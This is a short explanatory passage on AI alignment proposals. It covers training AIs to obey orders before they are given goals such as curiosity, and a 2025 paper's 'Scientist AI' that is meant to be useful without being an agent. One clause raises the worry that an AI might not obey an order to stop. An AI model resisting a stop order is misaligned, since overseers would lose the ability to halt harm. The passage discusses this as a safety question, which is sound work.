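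Alexander recommends training AIs to follow orders before giving them a goal such as curiosity. A person could then order an AI to explore, and order it to stop if it started doing harm. This is an advantage over making curiosity the final goal, though it depends on the AI obeying the order to stop as readily as the order to explore. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a more radical change, a "Scientist AI" that would be highly effective without being an agent. A developer who mainly wants knowledge might prefer such a system to an agent that seeks it out.
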